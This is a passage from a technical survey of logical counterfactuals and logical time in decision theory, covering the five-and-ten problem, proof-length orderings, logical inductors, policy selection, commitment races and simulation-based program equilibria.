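Garrabrant warned that these expectations might be badly wrong, and there is some reason to think so. The second step discards a sentence that contradicts the theory, however long it would take to find the contradiction. In the five-and-ten problem, a few short axioms about addition and multiplication are enough to work through the code of A() and prove that it returns 10. "A() = 5" contradicts these axioms together, so the procedure must discard at least one of them, even if A() runs for a million years. The proof of "if A() = 5 then U() = 5" may need the discarded axiom. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley met the same problem when they supposed that 13 had the factors 2 and 6 and had to alter multiplication.

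The procedure does somewhat better on Eisenstat's first example. Eisenstat pointed out that simply conditioning on the action goes wrong there for any reasonable assignment of probabilities to logical statements. If the assignment gives probability 1 to everything PA proves, it also gives probability 1 to a payoff of 0 given action 1. Garrabrant's procedure does not begin with PA, so the true sentence "PA is consistent" may come up before the last of the axioms that the misleading proof needs. In that case the procedure keeps that sentence and discards the axiom. Because this can happen, a payoff of 0 given action 1 is not certain.

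No algorithm can carry out the second step, or even approximate the resulting probabilities, because the step requires knowing which sentences are true. Garrabrant suggested checking consistency with PA instead of truth, which would make it possible to approximate the probabilities.

### Proofs as observations

In 2016, Jack Gallagher proposed counting a proof of length k as an observation at time k. Gallagher wanted to rule out loops like those in *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* by having influence run only forward in logical time, and considered proof length the most natural way to do this, and perhaps the only one.

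A false supposition still leads to a contradiction eventually, so Gallagher "censors" contradictions. Ordinary deduction amounts to a function that takes a set of sentences and returns everything that follows from them in one step. The censored function leaves out any sentence whose negation is already in the set.

In the five-and-ten problem, we can start with the axioms of arithmetic, the code of both programs and the supposition "A() = 5". Within a few steps we derive "U() = 5" and "A() is not 10". Much later, after working through the code of A(), we would derive "A() = 10", but the set already contains its negation, so we leave out "A() = 10" and keep the supposition.

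*Towards a Formalisation of Logical Counterfactuals*, which proposed the method of cut sets, gives a similar reason for trusting early results. If the supposition is closer to the conclusion than to the axioms, a short search will probably find the path from the supposition to the conclusion. This could explain why a logical inductor that has run only briefly often gives intuitively correct answers to logical counterfactuals.

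Censoring has no rule for when a sentence and its negation first appear in the same step. It also checks only one sentence at a time, and a prover can get around it by deriving a weaker sentence. Suppose that the old proof ends by deriving "A() = 10" from p and "if p then A() = 10". A prover can instead derive "A() = 10, or r", where r is any sentence. This is not the negation of a sentence in the set, so censoring allows it. Together with "A() is not 10", it implies r. Conclusions reached early are safe, because "U() = 0" cannot enter a set that already contains "U() is not 0". But once the old proof is nearly complete, the prover can derive any sentence that is still open, so the supposition provides no further information.

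Censoring also fails to stop a short backward inference. In Eisenstat's first example, "the search succeeded" follows from "A() = 1" and the agent's code in a step or two, long before anything contradicts it. To get the intended payoff, the search result has to come before the action in the order and stay fixed. Eisenstat agreed that Gallagher's ordering made intuitive sense in this example, but thought it would be difficult to define an order that matches intuition in general, partly because it is hard to have any intuition about the general case.

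Another participant, Daniel Satanove, objected that other clocks would probably work as well as proof length. For example, one could keep Gallagher's definition but delay every statement of the form a + b = c by one step, or apply any strictly increasing function to the times, such as doubling them.

Doubling the times is harmless because it leaves every fact in the same order, but the delay can change the order. If a sum and some other fact both have five-step proofs, they are simultaneous by Gallagher's clock, but the delay puts the sum second. A delay of two steps would reverse the order of a sum with a five-step proof and another fact with a six-step proof. With censoring, the order determines which of two incompatible sentences enters the set, so changing the clock can change the counterfactual. The proposal gives no reason to prefer one clock over the other.

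Satanove added that proof length suits a reasoner that goes through all proofs in order of length, but not one with a more directed search, and concluded that the times should describe how an agent learns theorems.

### Counterfactual induction

A contributor who writes as Diffractor tried to build proof-length counterfactuals into a logical inductor, an algorithm that treats its probabilities as prices in a market where simple programs trade shares in logical statements. Its ordinary conditional probabilities are unreliable when the condition is very improbable. The algorithm can learn that every statement in a series is false and give later ones tiny probabilities long before it could refute them. A trader can then cheaply distort the probabilities conditional on those statements.

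Diffractor also thought that people don't work out counterfactuals by dividing one probability by another. Someone who wonders how a shortage of Estonian lumber would affect pencil prices imagines the shortage and thinks about pencils. The new method therefore assigns each statement a value directly, given a set of assumptions S.

Diffractor's first idea was to divide the length of the shortest refutation of S and φ together by the length of the shortest refutation of S alone. If S takes 1,000 lines to refute and S with φ takes only 100, then φ gets 0.1. The trouble is that if φ has nothing to do with the contradiction in S, neither φ nor "not φ" shortens the refutation, so both get 1. If S is consistent and φ is compatible with it, the ratio is infinity divided by infinity. Diffractor kept the ratio only as an upper limit, with a change to the denominator, and required the values to meet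 five conditions:

1. **Proof length:** the value of φ is at most the length of the shortest refutation of S with φ, divided by the length of the shortest refutation of S with any statement that follows from S by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone.
2. **Equivalence:** two statements have the same value if that simple logic shows them to be equivalent given S.
3. **Excluded middle:** the values of φ and "not φ" add up to 1.
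4. **Unitarity:** S itself has a value of 1.
5. **Subadditivity:** the value of "φ or ψ" is no more than the values of φ and ψ added together.

The denominator in the first condition deals with equivalences that take a long time to prove. Suppose S takes 1,000 lines to refute, but 100 with φ and 100 with ψ, and that ψ is equivalent to "not φ" by a long argument. The original ratio limits φ and ψ to 0.1 each, although the second and third conditions require them to add up to 1. But "φ or ψ" follows from S by simple logic, and one can refute it in about 200 lines by refuting φ and then ψ. With 200 as the denominator, each can be as high as 0.5. This works only if the simple logic cannot refute S by itself, which became clear through a commenter's questions.

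Without the second condition, traders could make a guaranteed profit. Let φ and ψ be equivalent statements, both long enough that the proof-length condition hardly limits their values, and suppose that φ is worth 0.2 and "not ψ" is worth 0.3. The market gives equivalent statements the same price, so the prices of φ and "not ψ" add up to 1. Whatever the two prices are, betting against both costs 1 in total and pays 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, a profit of 0.5.

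The third condition is needed for prices to settle. If φ and "not φ" could both have high values, their prices could fluctuate forever without traders being able to profit from the changes and so correct them. The fourth requires only that one accept what one has assumed. The fifth is there because joining a refutation of φ to a refutation of ψ refutes "φ or ψ", so the shortest refutation of "φ or ψ" should be no longer than the two combined.

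Values that meet these conditions need not be probabilities. Diffractor's example has four events, exactly one of which happens. A statement that one of the listed events happens has a value of 1/2 if it lists one, two or three events, and 1 if it lists all four. A statement and its negation add up to 1, and no "or" statement is worth more than its parts combined. But if these values were probabilities, the four statements that each list three events would add up to 3, because each event appears in three of them. They add up to only 2. If a market used these values as prices, a trader could sell a bet on each of the four events, receive 2 and pay out 1.

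The two unrelated statements φ and ψ from LaVictoire's valuation are an example of this. The four events are the four combinations of truth values for φ and ψ, and proof length gives no reason to put any group of one, two or three of them above or below 1/2.

These values can violate even the rule that a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. A complicated statement may be harder to refute than a simple one it implies, because one first has to prove the implication. Diffractor could design the market's prices to follow the rule anyway.

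Diffractor was fairly sure that values satisfying the first four conditions always exist as long as simple logic cannot refute S, but could not show that the fifth is compatible with the others. Diffractor asked readers for counterexamples, or for a way of counting proof lengths that would guarantee all five, and left for a later post the argument that the market resists guaranteed profits.

Solving that problem would not fix Eisenstat's examples. If S contains "A() = 1" and the axioms of PA that the first misleading proof uses, then S is consistent and refutes "U() = 10". The first condition then divides a finite length by infinity, so a payoff of 10 has a value of 0. Adding "PA is consistent" to S makes a high value possible, as it did for LaVictoire, but the example with the digit of π then fails in the same way as before.

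## Ordering facts by computing time and strength of logic

In LaVictoire's repair, one extra axiom made a long proof short and so changed the valuations. Extra axioms can also change an order of logical facts by shortening proofs. Demski used a toy model to show the trouble this causes. In the model, a theorem prover works through every theorem in some order, for example from the shortest proof to the longest. A fact's logical time is when the prover reaches it, much as in Gallagher's proposal. A supposition may change only the facts that the prover reaches later.

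### A predictor with a stronger logic

Suppose an agent reasons in PA, while a predictor looks for a proof of the agent's action in a stronger theory. The stronger theory has a short proof of the action, so the predictor soon finds it. PA has no short proof of the action, but it does have a short proof of the predictor's output, because the predictor's search is short and a PA proof can trace it step by step. The prediction therefore comes before the action in PA's order, and the agent concludes that it cannot influence the prediction.

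We can see from outside that the prediction does depend on the action, and Demski observes that agents could do better by acting as if they control the predictor. He compares this to time travel, because the predictor uses a fact that is in its future under PA's order.

One reasoner can be later than another in logical time because it can use longer proofs or because it has stronger axioms. In Demski's model, the agent has an oracle that gives it proofs of any length, and the predictor has the stronger axioms, so each is later than the other in one respect. Ordering facts by proof length in a single theory doesn't account for the strength of the axioms.

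### How much a stronger logic can shorten a proof

Let G be the sentence "PA has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols", where a googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros. If G had such a proof, PA could also prove that the proof exists, which contradicts G. So if PA is consistent, G is true.

This argument is a short proof of G in PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent". PA can also prove G without the axiom, by listing every string with fewer than a googolplex symbols and checking that none of them is a proof of G. But because G is true, every proof of it in PA has at least a googolplex symbols.

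In 1936, Kurt Gödel stated a general theorem about how much a stronger logic can shorten proofs. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) presents it as a comparison between Peano arithmetic (PA) and second-order arithmetic, which also allows general statements about sets of numbers. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorem of PA has a proof of k steps in second-order arithmetic but no proof of f(k) steps or fewer in PA. The same holds between each higher order of arithmetic and the one below it.

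Gödel never published a proof of his theorem on the lengths of proofs. Others proved versions that measure length in symbols. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for length measured in steps, as Gödel had measured it.

Therefore, no computable rule can convert PA's clock into the clock of a stronger theory, and the two clocks can put two facts in different orders. For example, a fact whose shortest proof has a million symbols in both theories comes long before G in PA, but after G once we add the consistency axiom.

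### When computing power makes an agent poorer

The philosopher and computer scientist Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, now called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent can compute everything the predictor does. The predictor cannot simulate the agent, but it knows how the agent makes decisions and how much computing power the agent has.

The agent runs the predictor's program and finds out what is in the opaque box. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so the agent takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning without any simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that predictably took only the opaque box without checking would get $1,000,000.

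*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through a formal version that goes back to Slepnev. It uses PA and ZFC. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is strong enough to prove that PA's theorems are true. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000 (the contents of both boxes when the opaque one is full), then for a proof that one yields $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the action in the first proof it finds. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent does.

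Suppose first that the agent uses ZFC, up to some maximum proof length, and the predictor uses PA with no limit. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does, so the agent can prove that taking one box brings $1,000,000. It finds no proof that any action brings $1,001,000, since that would require a wrong prediction. It takes one box, and the predictor fills it.

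Suppose the two swap theories, so that the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a maximum length and the agent searches PA proofs without a limit. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove what it outputs. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000 and doesn't prove a higher payoff for any choice, so the agent still takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

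A commenter pointed out that PA does not prove that ZFC is consistent, so the second agent is arguably right to distrust the prediction and take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that PA proves that taking one box brings nothing and does not prove that it brings $1,000,000. As in Eisenstat's first counterexample, the agent is certain about something it should be unsure of.

Participants also dispute whether the problem is fair. One critic joked about a "predictor" that is a single line of code that always defects, with a note claiming that it defects only because it knows the other player will. No agent should try to influence such a program. Another participant agreed that a predictor can be too weak to matter, but did not want to drop the problem. Distinguishing predictors that matter from those that don't requires knowing whether the predictor's output would change if the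 agent's choice did, which the order was supposed to settle.

### Deciding before the predictor has finished

A powerful agent could try to solve the problem by thinking less. Suppose the predictor searches for a proof that the agent takes one box, using PA and the axiom that PA is consistent. If the agent uses only a small part of the time the predictor has, it can reason that taking one box now would give the predictor a short proof to find, so the box would be full. The agent doesn't have to trust the extra axiom, because it only needs the proof to exist.

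An agent that always stops early does badly on problems where longer thought helps, so the agent would have to work out when to stop. The participant who described this example thought it would need a proof length short enough that the predictor could still prove what the agent does, but long enough for the agent to prove that the predictor makes no mistakes in its limited time. Without that second proof, the agent cannot rule out getting the money from both boxes. The participant considered it very unlikely that any proof length would meet both conditions, because of bounded versions of Löb's theorem. Critch (2016) proved such a version in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, so limiting proof length does not by itself avoid Löb's theorem.

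Work on proof length suggests that the second condition may hold only very late. A wrong prediction about a program that stops would contradict the result of running it, so the agent could rule out mistakes by proving that the predictor's theory has no contradiction within n symbols, for a large enough n. Pavel Pudlák showed that PA can prove this about itself fairly briefly, using a number of symbols proportional to n.

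Pudlák conjectured that, for PA with the consistency axiom, the proofs in PA get longer faster than any fixed power of n. If he is right, the agent would need far more time than the predictor to check the predictor's logic. Nobody has proved the conjecture. Monroe (2026), in *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, notes that such a lower bound would imply that NP differs from coNP, and therefore that P differs from NP.

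### A market in statements

Demski merges the two dimensions by replacing proofs with the changing probabilities of a logical inductor, which are the prices in its market. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats each logical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The inductor sets new prices each day, while a slow theorem prover publishes more theorems.

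Each trading program must be efficient, meaning its running time on day n is at most some fixed power of n. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. To construct one, *Logical Induction* combines the traders into a single "supertrader", which takes more of them into account each day. The algorithm then looks for prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain by trading.

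Such prices can approach the truth before a proof is available. Suppose every program in a list returns 0 but takes extremely long to run, and on day n the market sets a price for "program n returns 0". If that price were below, say, 90 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy shares on those days and collect $1 for each once the theorem prover proved the statement. By spacing out its purchases, the trader could make unlimited profits while never risking much. A logical inductor rules this out, so its prices must approach $1, even if nobody can run program n until long after day n. When there is no pattern to exploit, the prices approach the observed frequencies. For example, the probability that a very distant digit of π is 7 approaches 10% if the digit is too hard to predict.

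The statements can also be about other agents. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests using logical induction to estimate, before anyone finds a proof, how likely an unfamiliar program is to cooperate.

A trader may also search for proofs in a stronger theory and buy shares in whatever that theory proves about programs. If the theory is right, the trader profits until the market's prices agree with it. An inductor that runs for long enough therefore learns to predict what a stronger logic would prove. Demski concludes that computing time and logical strength become "more or less the same", so the inductor's day measures both.

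This conclusion is about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm wastes resources and that its good properties hold only in the limit or with poor guarantees on how soon they appear. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a task needs. So nobody can say how many days of trading equal a step from PA to ZFC. The argument also requires the theorem prover to eventually check the stronger theory's claims, which it can do when they are about programs that stop.

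### Early forecasts of later agents

Demski argues that two agents can predict each other even on a single clock, which would seem to require one of them to come first. If an agent eventually settles into a reliable pattern of choices, inductors that have run for much less time can forecast it from what similar agents do in similar situations. For patterns that an efficient program can write down, this follows from a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues. The example above illustrates this if one replaces "program n returns 0" with "the agent takes one box in problem n". The theorem does not give a time by which the forecasts become good, and Demski's claim does not cover agents that never settle.

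Demski also says that agents that choose by an inductor's expected payoffs converge roughly to correlated equilibria when they play each other. In a correlated equilibrium, each player acts on a signal, and the signals may be related, as with drivers at a traffic light. No player can gain by ignoring its signal if the others follow theirs. Demski gives no proof or exact statement of this result. He is also dissatisfied with it, because these agents consider only the payoff of the present decision and so do worse even on that decision.

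*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) handles mutual prediction without putting one agent before the other. It describes agents that predict universes containing agents like themselves. These agents all consult an oracle whose answers must be consistent with their behaviour, and the paper shows that such an oracle exists.

Finally, Demski argues that a late agent always adds a little information, even when an early predictor forecasts it well. The predictor has not run the agent's computation, so it might be wrong, and this small chance of error breaks the loop. The argument is informal and has exceptions. Suppose an agent counts to a very large number and then takes one box whatever happens. PA can prove the agent's choice from its code without going through the count, so the prediction could be wrong only if PA is inconsistent. Demski mentions a similar risk, that adding axioms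 to strengthen a logic can make it inconsistent.

### Prices for actions the agent never takes

The natural way to get an action's expected payoff from an inductor is to use conditional prices. A bet on the payoff given an action is refunded if the agent takes a different action.

Garrabrant showed how this fails in the five-and-ten problem. The agent takes the $5 if its expected payoff given that action is higher, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and uses conditional bets to keep the expected payoff near 5 for taking the $5 and near 0 for taking the $10, so the agent takes the $5. The bets about the $5 were accurate, and the market cancels the bets about the $10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The agent takes the $5 forever, and no other trader has enough money to correct the price.

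A commenter replied that the payoffs here are easy to prove, so the inductor could avoid this failure by giving probability 1 to whatever is already proved and respecting simple logical consequences. The difficulty remains when the agent cannot prove the payoffs.

The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes any action whose market probability falls below some small ε. The trader's bets about the $10 then sometimes count, and the agent learns to take the $10 nearly all the time. But exploration causes a different failure when the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's action. In Garrabrant's example, the agent receives the bill it takes plus $100 times the market's probability that it takes the $5. An agent that predictably took the $5 would get about $105. But the market cannot predict when the agent will explore, so exploring does not change the prediction. Each day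 the $10 seems worth $5 more, and the agent learns to take it. The market then predicts this, and the agent gets little more than $10.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes agents that consider hypotheses, each with a recommended action and a promised reward. The agents must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose high promised rewards materialize. They need not estimate the value of actions they never take. In the five-and-ten problem, the hypothesis "take the $10 and get 10" passes its tests, so such an agent cannot stay with the $5. The paper also proves a folk theorem about the range of strategies such agents can converge to when they play each other. It does not assume that agents know all logical truths, and its examples include bets on digits of π.

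### Choosing a policy from an early state

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski has the agent use an early state of its inductor to decide how to use a later one. Suppose the agent can run its inductor to day n. It first runs the inductor to day f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n, such as the logarithm of n. It then uses the prices of day f(n) to choose the policy with the highest expected payoff. A policy is a program that takes the prices of day n and returns an action. Finally, the agent runs the inductor to day n and takes the action the policy returns.

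For example, let n be 1,000,000 and let the predictor run its own inductor to day 1,000. With logarithms to base 2, the agent chooses its policy on about day 20. It does not yet know what the predictor will output, but the predictor has time to work out which policy the agent chose. The agent can therefore expect a full box if it chooses to take one box. It will be able to compute the prediction by day 1,000,000, but its policy is to take one box anyway. (A real inductor would know very little on day 20, and Demski's claims are about what happens as n grows.)

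The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If it puts in the million whenever it is at least 95% confident that the agent will take one box, the agent does best by taking one box just over 95% of the time, and gets about $1,000,050 on average. If it puts in an amount proportional to its confidence, the agent does best by always taking one box.

Policy selection still needs exploration, so the agent sometimes chooses a policy at random. These choices are unpredictable on day f(n), but a later predictor can compute them. Unlike Garrabrant's exploring agent, this agent therefore sees how the predictor responds to the policies it tries.

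The agent chooses its policy too late if the prices on day f(n) already reveal the predictor's output, because taking both boxes then looks better by $1,000 again. It chooses too early if the traders have not had time to correct bad prices. A slow-growing f also delays good decisions. For example, if the inductor needs 100 days to form sensible beliefs about a problem, and f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n, the agent cannot use those beliefs to choose a policy until n reaches 2^100, or about 10^30.

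Demski offers no principled way to choose f and calls policy selection "just a dirty trick". In the comments, Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the very start and decide then. Demski answered that its first beliefs would be too poor to recognize them. Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier state, from day f(f(n)), to decide how to use the state from day f(n). Martín Soto replied that extra stages better protect the agent from learning too much but also leave more decisions to a state that has too little information. He considers the general problem unsolvable, because one cannot know which information to ignore without first thinking about it. His conclusion seems right for a rule meant to work in every problem, but a particular f may still work well for the problems an agent actually meets.

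The choice of f also affects what counts as depending on the agent. Demski says that each level of computing power gives a different picture of how the outcome depends on the choice, and that none of them is the correct one. The prediction still varies with the policy on an early day but is already fixed by a later one. The inductor provides a single time scale, but one still has to choose which day's predictions to use.

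Even a good choice of f does not seem to solve Troll Bridge. Here the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring, and the argument that kept the earlier probabilistic agent off the bridge applies again. A slower-growing f delays the proof that crossing is bad, but as long as f keeps growing, the agent eventually finds the proof.

Demski only sketched this argument. The researcher Paul Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money wanted the agent to cross. Demski expected the trader to lose its money once the theorem prover showed that crossing was bad, but agreed that someone should check the argument more thoroughly. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes another decision theory built on logical inductors, and basic questions about its performance are also unsettled.

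### Early beliefs about later questions

Policy selection uses an early state to judge situations that arise much later. An ordinary inductor has explicit prices for only a limited number of statements on each day, so a later question may be about a statement it has not priced. The missing price is hard to compute afterwards, because traders may base their bets on the price of any other statement, and all the prices depend on each other.

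*UDT1.01: Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* (2024) addresses this by putting the prices in a partial order. It describes a hotel with infinitely many floors, where floor n holds the statements that are n symbols long. A trader betting on a statement may use only prices from the same or lower floors and the same or earlier days. For example, the price of a 20-symbol statement on day 5 may depend on that of a 10-symbol statement on day 3, but not on any price from day 6 or any price on floor 30. Only finitely many prices come before any given price, so one can compute it when needed. Traders also divide their money between floors, which stops them from spending more than they have on infinitely many statements.

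The construction works with any partial order that meets five conditions. One of them, "No Time Travel", is that a price cannot depend on a later day's prices. Such an order limits the information a belief may use, but it does not put an agent's choice before its payoff.

The early state gets computing time in proportion to the length of the question. If it gets about 12 seconds for the trillionth digit of π, it gets about 15 for the quadrillionth, and neither is nearly enough to compute the digit. It can still determine immediately that 206,892,346 is even.

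The limit depends on notation, as Hobson's distances between statements did. Writing the billion in "the billionth digit" as a sum of a billion ones gives an early state enough time to compute the digit, which it may not have with a shorter notation. The 2024 proposal's author also tried to make a full decision procedure behave sensibly with this inductor, but got lost in the technical details and encouraged others to try.

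## Using the order in games: who predicts whom

In policy selection, an agent chooses its policy before it can work out what a predictor will do. In a game, both players can be predictors. Each player's action is the output of a program, and each player can try to work out the other's action before choosing its own. The player who succeeds is later in logical time, even if it acts first by the clock, because its choice depends on the other's.

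### The game of chicken

Two drivers, Ann and Bob, speed toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each cell of the table gives Ann's payoff and then Bob's.

| | Bob swerves | Bob goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This game has three: Ann goes straight and Bob swerves, Bob goes straight and Ann swerves, or each goes straight with 10% probability. The table gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

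An order in logical time can settle the matter. Suppose Ann's program returns "straight" without considering Bob, while Bob's program works out what Ann's returns and then picks the best reply. Bob's program finds that Ann will go straight, so it swerves and loses 1 rather than crashing and losing 10. Ann gets 1. Even if Bob's program does all this on Monday and locks his steering wheel, and Ann's program does not run until Friday, Bob still comes second in logical time, because only his choice depends on the other player's.

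Bob loses here because he predicts the other player, although predicting others usually helps. Demski noted that two agents trying to predict each other compete to be later in logical time, but that in games like chicken an agent in some sense wants to be earlier.

Ann gains only if Bob models her. If his program also returns "straight" without modelling her, they crash. Suppose Ann thinks that Bob models her with probability q and is otherwise committed to going straight. Going straight then brings her q − 10(1 − q) on average. Swerving brings her −1 in both cases, because Bob goes straight whether he foresees her swerve or is already committed. Committing is better only if q is above 9/11, or about 82%. If both players are this confident that the other will model them, both commit and lose 10.

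### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, extended this to agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, and threatens others whenever it expects them to give in. The agent that commits first can therefore control much of what the others do. "First" refers to the order in which each agent learns about the others along its own timeline, not to clock time, and each agent adapts to whatever commitments it has learned about so far.

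More thought would lead to better commitments, but an agent that keeps thinking may learn of someone else's commitment and have to adapt. So agents are under pressure to commit while they still know little. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two agents each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different textbook rules for what is fair. When they meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and neither can back down.

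An updateless agent acts on the policy that looks best from an earlier state of knowledge. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. As with policy selection, choosing earlier makes an agent harder to exploit but more likely to choose something foolish.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar disaster in 1984. Two people share an island, and one of them always carries out his threats. He has a bomb, and enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, which makes threatening him pointless. One day the first man forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The other ignores the threat, the first man carries it out, and both die.

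One reply to Kokotajlo is that a commitment is useless unless the other player learns of it. In chicken, a driver wearing a blindfold can't see the other driver throw away the steering wheel, so the other driver gains nothing by doing it. Kokotajlo answered that refusing to look also resembles a commitment, because the blindfolded driver has decided to act on prior beliefs, hoping the other will adapt.

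Yudkowsky argued that a sensible agent can make early commitments unprofitable. Suppose one player proposes how to divide $10, and both get nothing if the other refuses. If the proposer demands $6 and the responder considers $5 fair, the responder can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages just under $5, however early it committed to the demand, and would have done better to ask for $5.

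But the proposer may have committed to a different idea of fairness, and to punishing responders who use any other. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable agents to avoid such contests, but agreed that he could only describe what a solution should look like, not derive one. The problem remains open for agents that do not already share a standard of fairness.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) disputes the time pressure. An agent can take as long as it likes to choose a commitment, provided it does not simulate the other agent until it has committed. If both agents do this, their demands may overlap, so the post proposes punishments that keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster. Suppose each player commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus another half a point for every point by which its own share falls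 short of 51%. They first get 50% each, which the first rule cuts to 49%. Each is now 2 points short, so each destroys another point of the other's share. This increases the shortfall and leads to further, smaller cuts, until both players end with 47%. They lose 6 points in total from an overlap of 2 points, far less than they would lose in a crash.

Three days after defending the scheme with 75% confidence, its author found a possibly fatal flaw. An agent seems to gain by adding an exception for opponents that committed irrevocably before they could have known about the exception, and yielding to them. The exception does not encourage such opponents, since it excludes anyone who commits because of it. But if enough agents add it, an agent that commits early and blindly wins, and the race to commit first returns. The author still thinks the punishments can limit the damage from overlapping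 demands, but this is a much smaller claim than the one in the title.

Other proposals change the conditions under which commitments take effect. *Boomerang* describes a protocol with a compulsory delay. When the delay ends, each participant confirms or withdraws its commitment, and can make that choice depend on what others decided. This gives participants who would have crashed a chance to notice, but only if they have adopted the protocol.

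Safe Pareto improvements are meant to make failure less harmful when players disagree about who should win. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), players submit programs that read each other's code and can renegotiate a bad outcome. Players who choose what looks best to them then secure certain minimum payoffs without agreeing in advance on a particular improvement.

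Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study joint commitments to replace a game with a better one that has the same strategic structure. For example, suppose we replace every payoff x in chicken with (x + 1)/2. A player who goes straight while the other swerves still gets 1, but a crash now gives each player −4.5 instead of −10. No outcome is worse for either player, and neither has a new reason to swerve or go straight, because all the differences between payoffs are halved. The players can therefore agree to the change even if they disagree about how the original game would have gone. However, no actions in the original game produce these payoffs, so the players need another source of value. Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider payments between the players and insurance-like contracts with an outsider. These methods don't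 remove the race to commit, and the players still have to make the joint commitment before either has locked in a conflicting one.

### One-shot games as repeated games

Logical time can also help players cooperate. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma from Filan's podcast episode *49* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, each player either defects by taking $1 or cooperates by giving the other player $3.

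| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Bob does, Ann gets $1 more by defecting, and the same is true for Bob. If they play once and care only about their own money, the standard prediction is that both defect and get $1 each, although they could have had $3 each by cooperating. Players who meet repeatedly can do better with tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move.

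Demski argued that in logical time all games are repeated. An agent predicts its current game by studying similar games that are small enough to work through, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. The outcomes of these games are logical facts, and an agent that has worked them out comes after them in logical time, as the chess player came after the losing game she imagined. The agent can then treat those outcomes as earlier rounds and play tit for tat in a game that is played only once.

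Suppose an agent with n steps of thought works out what its opponent would do with n − 1 steps and copies that action. An agent with no steps has nothing to copy, so its action must be chosen some other way. In each cell, C means cooperate, D means defect, and Ann's action comes first.

| Steps of thought | Both start with C | Both start with D | Ann starts with C, Bob with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C, C | D, D | C, D |
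| 1 | C, C | D, D | D, C |
| 2 | C, C | D, D | C, D |
| 3 | C, C | D, D | D, C |

Thinking longer only passes on the choices the players made at step zero, before they had thought at all. If both cooperated then, they cooperate after any amount of thought, and if both defected, they always defect. If one cooperated and the other defected, each extra step of thought swaps their choices. With a million steps, Ann gets nothing and Bob gets $4, while one more step would reverse this.

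A second difficulty arises if the players know how many steps they have. Bob with n steps copies Ann with n − 1 steps, so Ann can defect at step n without changing his choice and gain $1. Bob can do the same. Both then defect at step n whatever happened at step n − 1, so cooperating at step n − 1 no longer achieves anything. The same argument applies at each earlier step. This is a known problem in repeated games where the players know which round is last.

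### Simulating the opponent

The simplest program that copies its opponent has no steps to count. It runs the opponent's program and does the same. Against itself it never stops, because each copy waits for the next. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a small random chance:

```
def program(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run opponent against this program and copy its action
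```

When two copies play, each simulation either cooperates at once, with probability ε, or starts another simulation. If ε is 5%, they start 19 simulations on average before one cooperates at once. Each earlier copy in the chain then takes the same action, so both players cooperate. The program loses little to an opponent that always defects, because it cooperates with that opponent only 5% of the time.

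The random stop replaces step zero and also removes the problem of a known last round. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe the simulations as a repeated game in the players' heads. A simulated program cannot determine how many steps come after it, just as players in a game that ends at random cannot tell which round is the last. An opponent therefore can't limit its defection to steps where it would go unnoticed. Cooperating one percentage point more often costs the opponent 1 cent on average, but it makes the program cooperate 0.95 points more often, which earns the opponent 2.85 cents, so its best response is to always cooperate.

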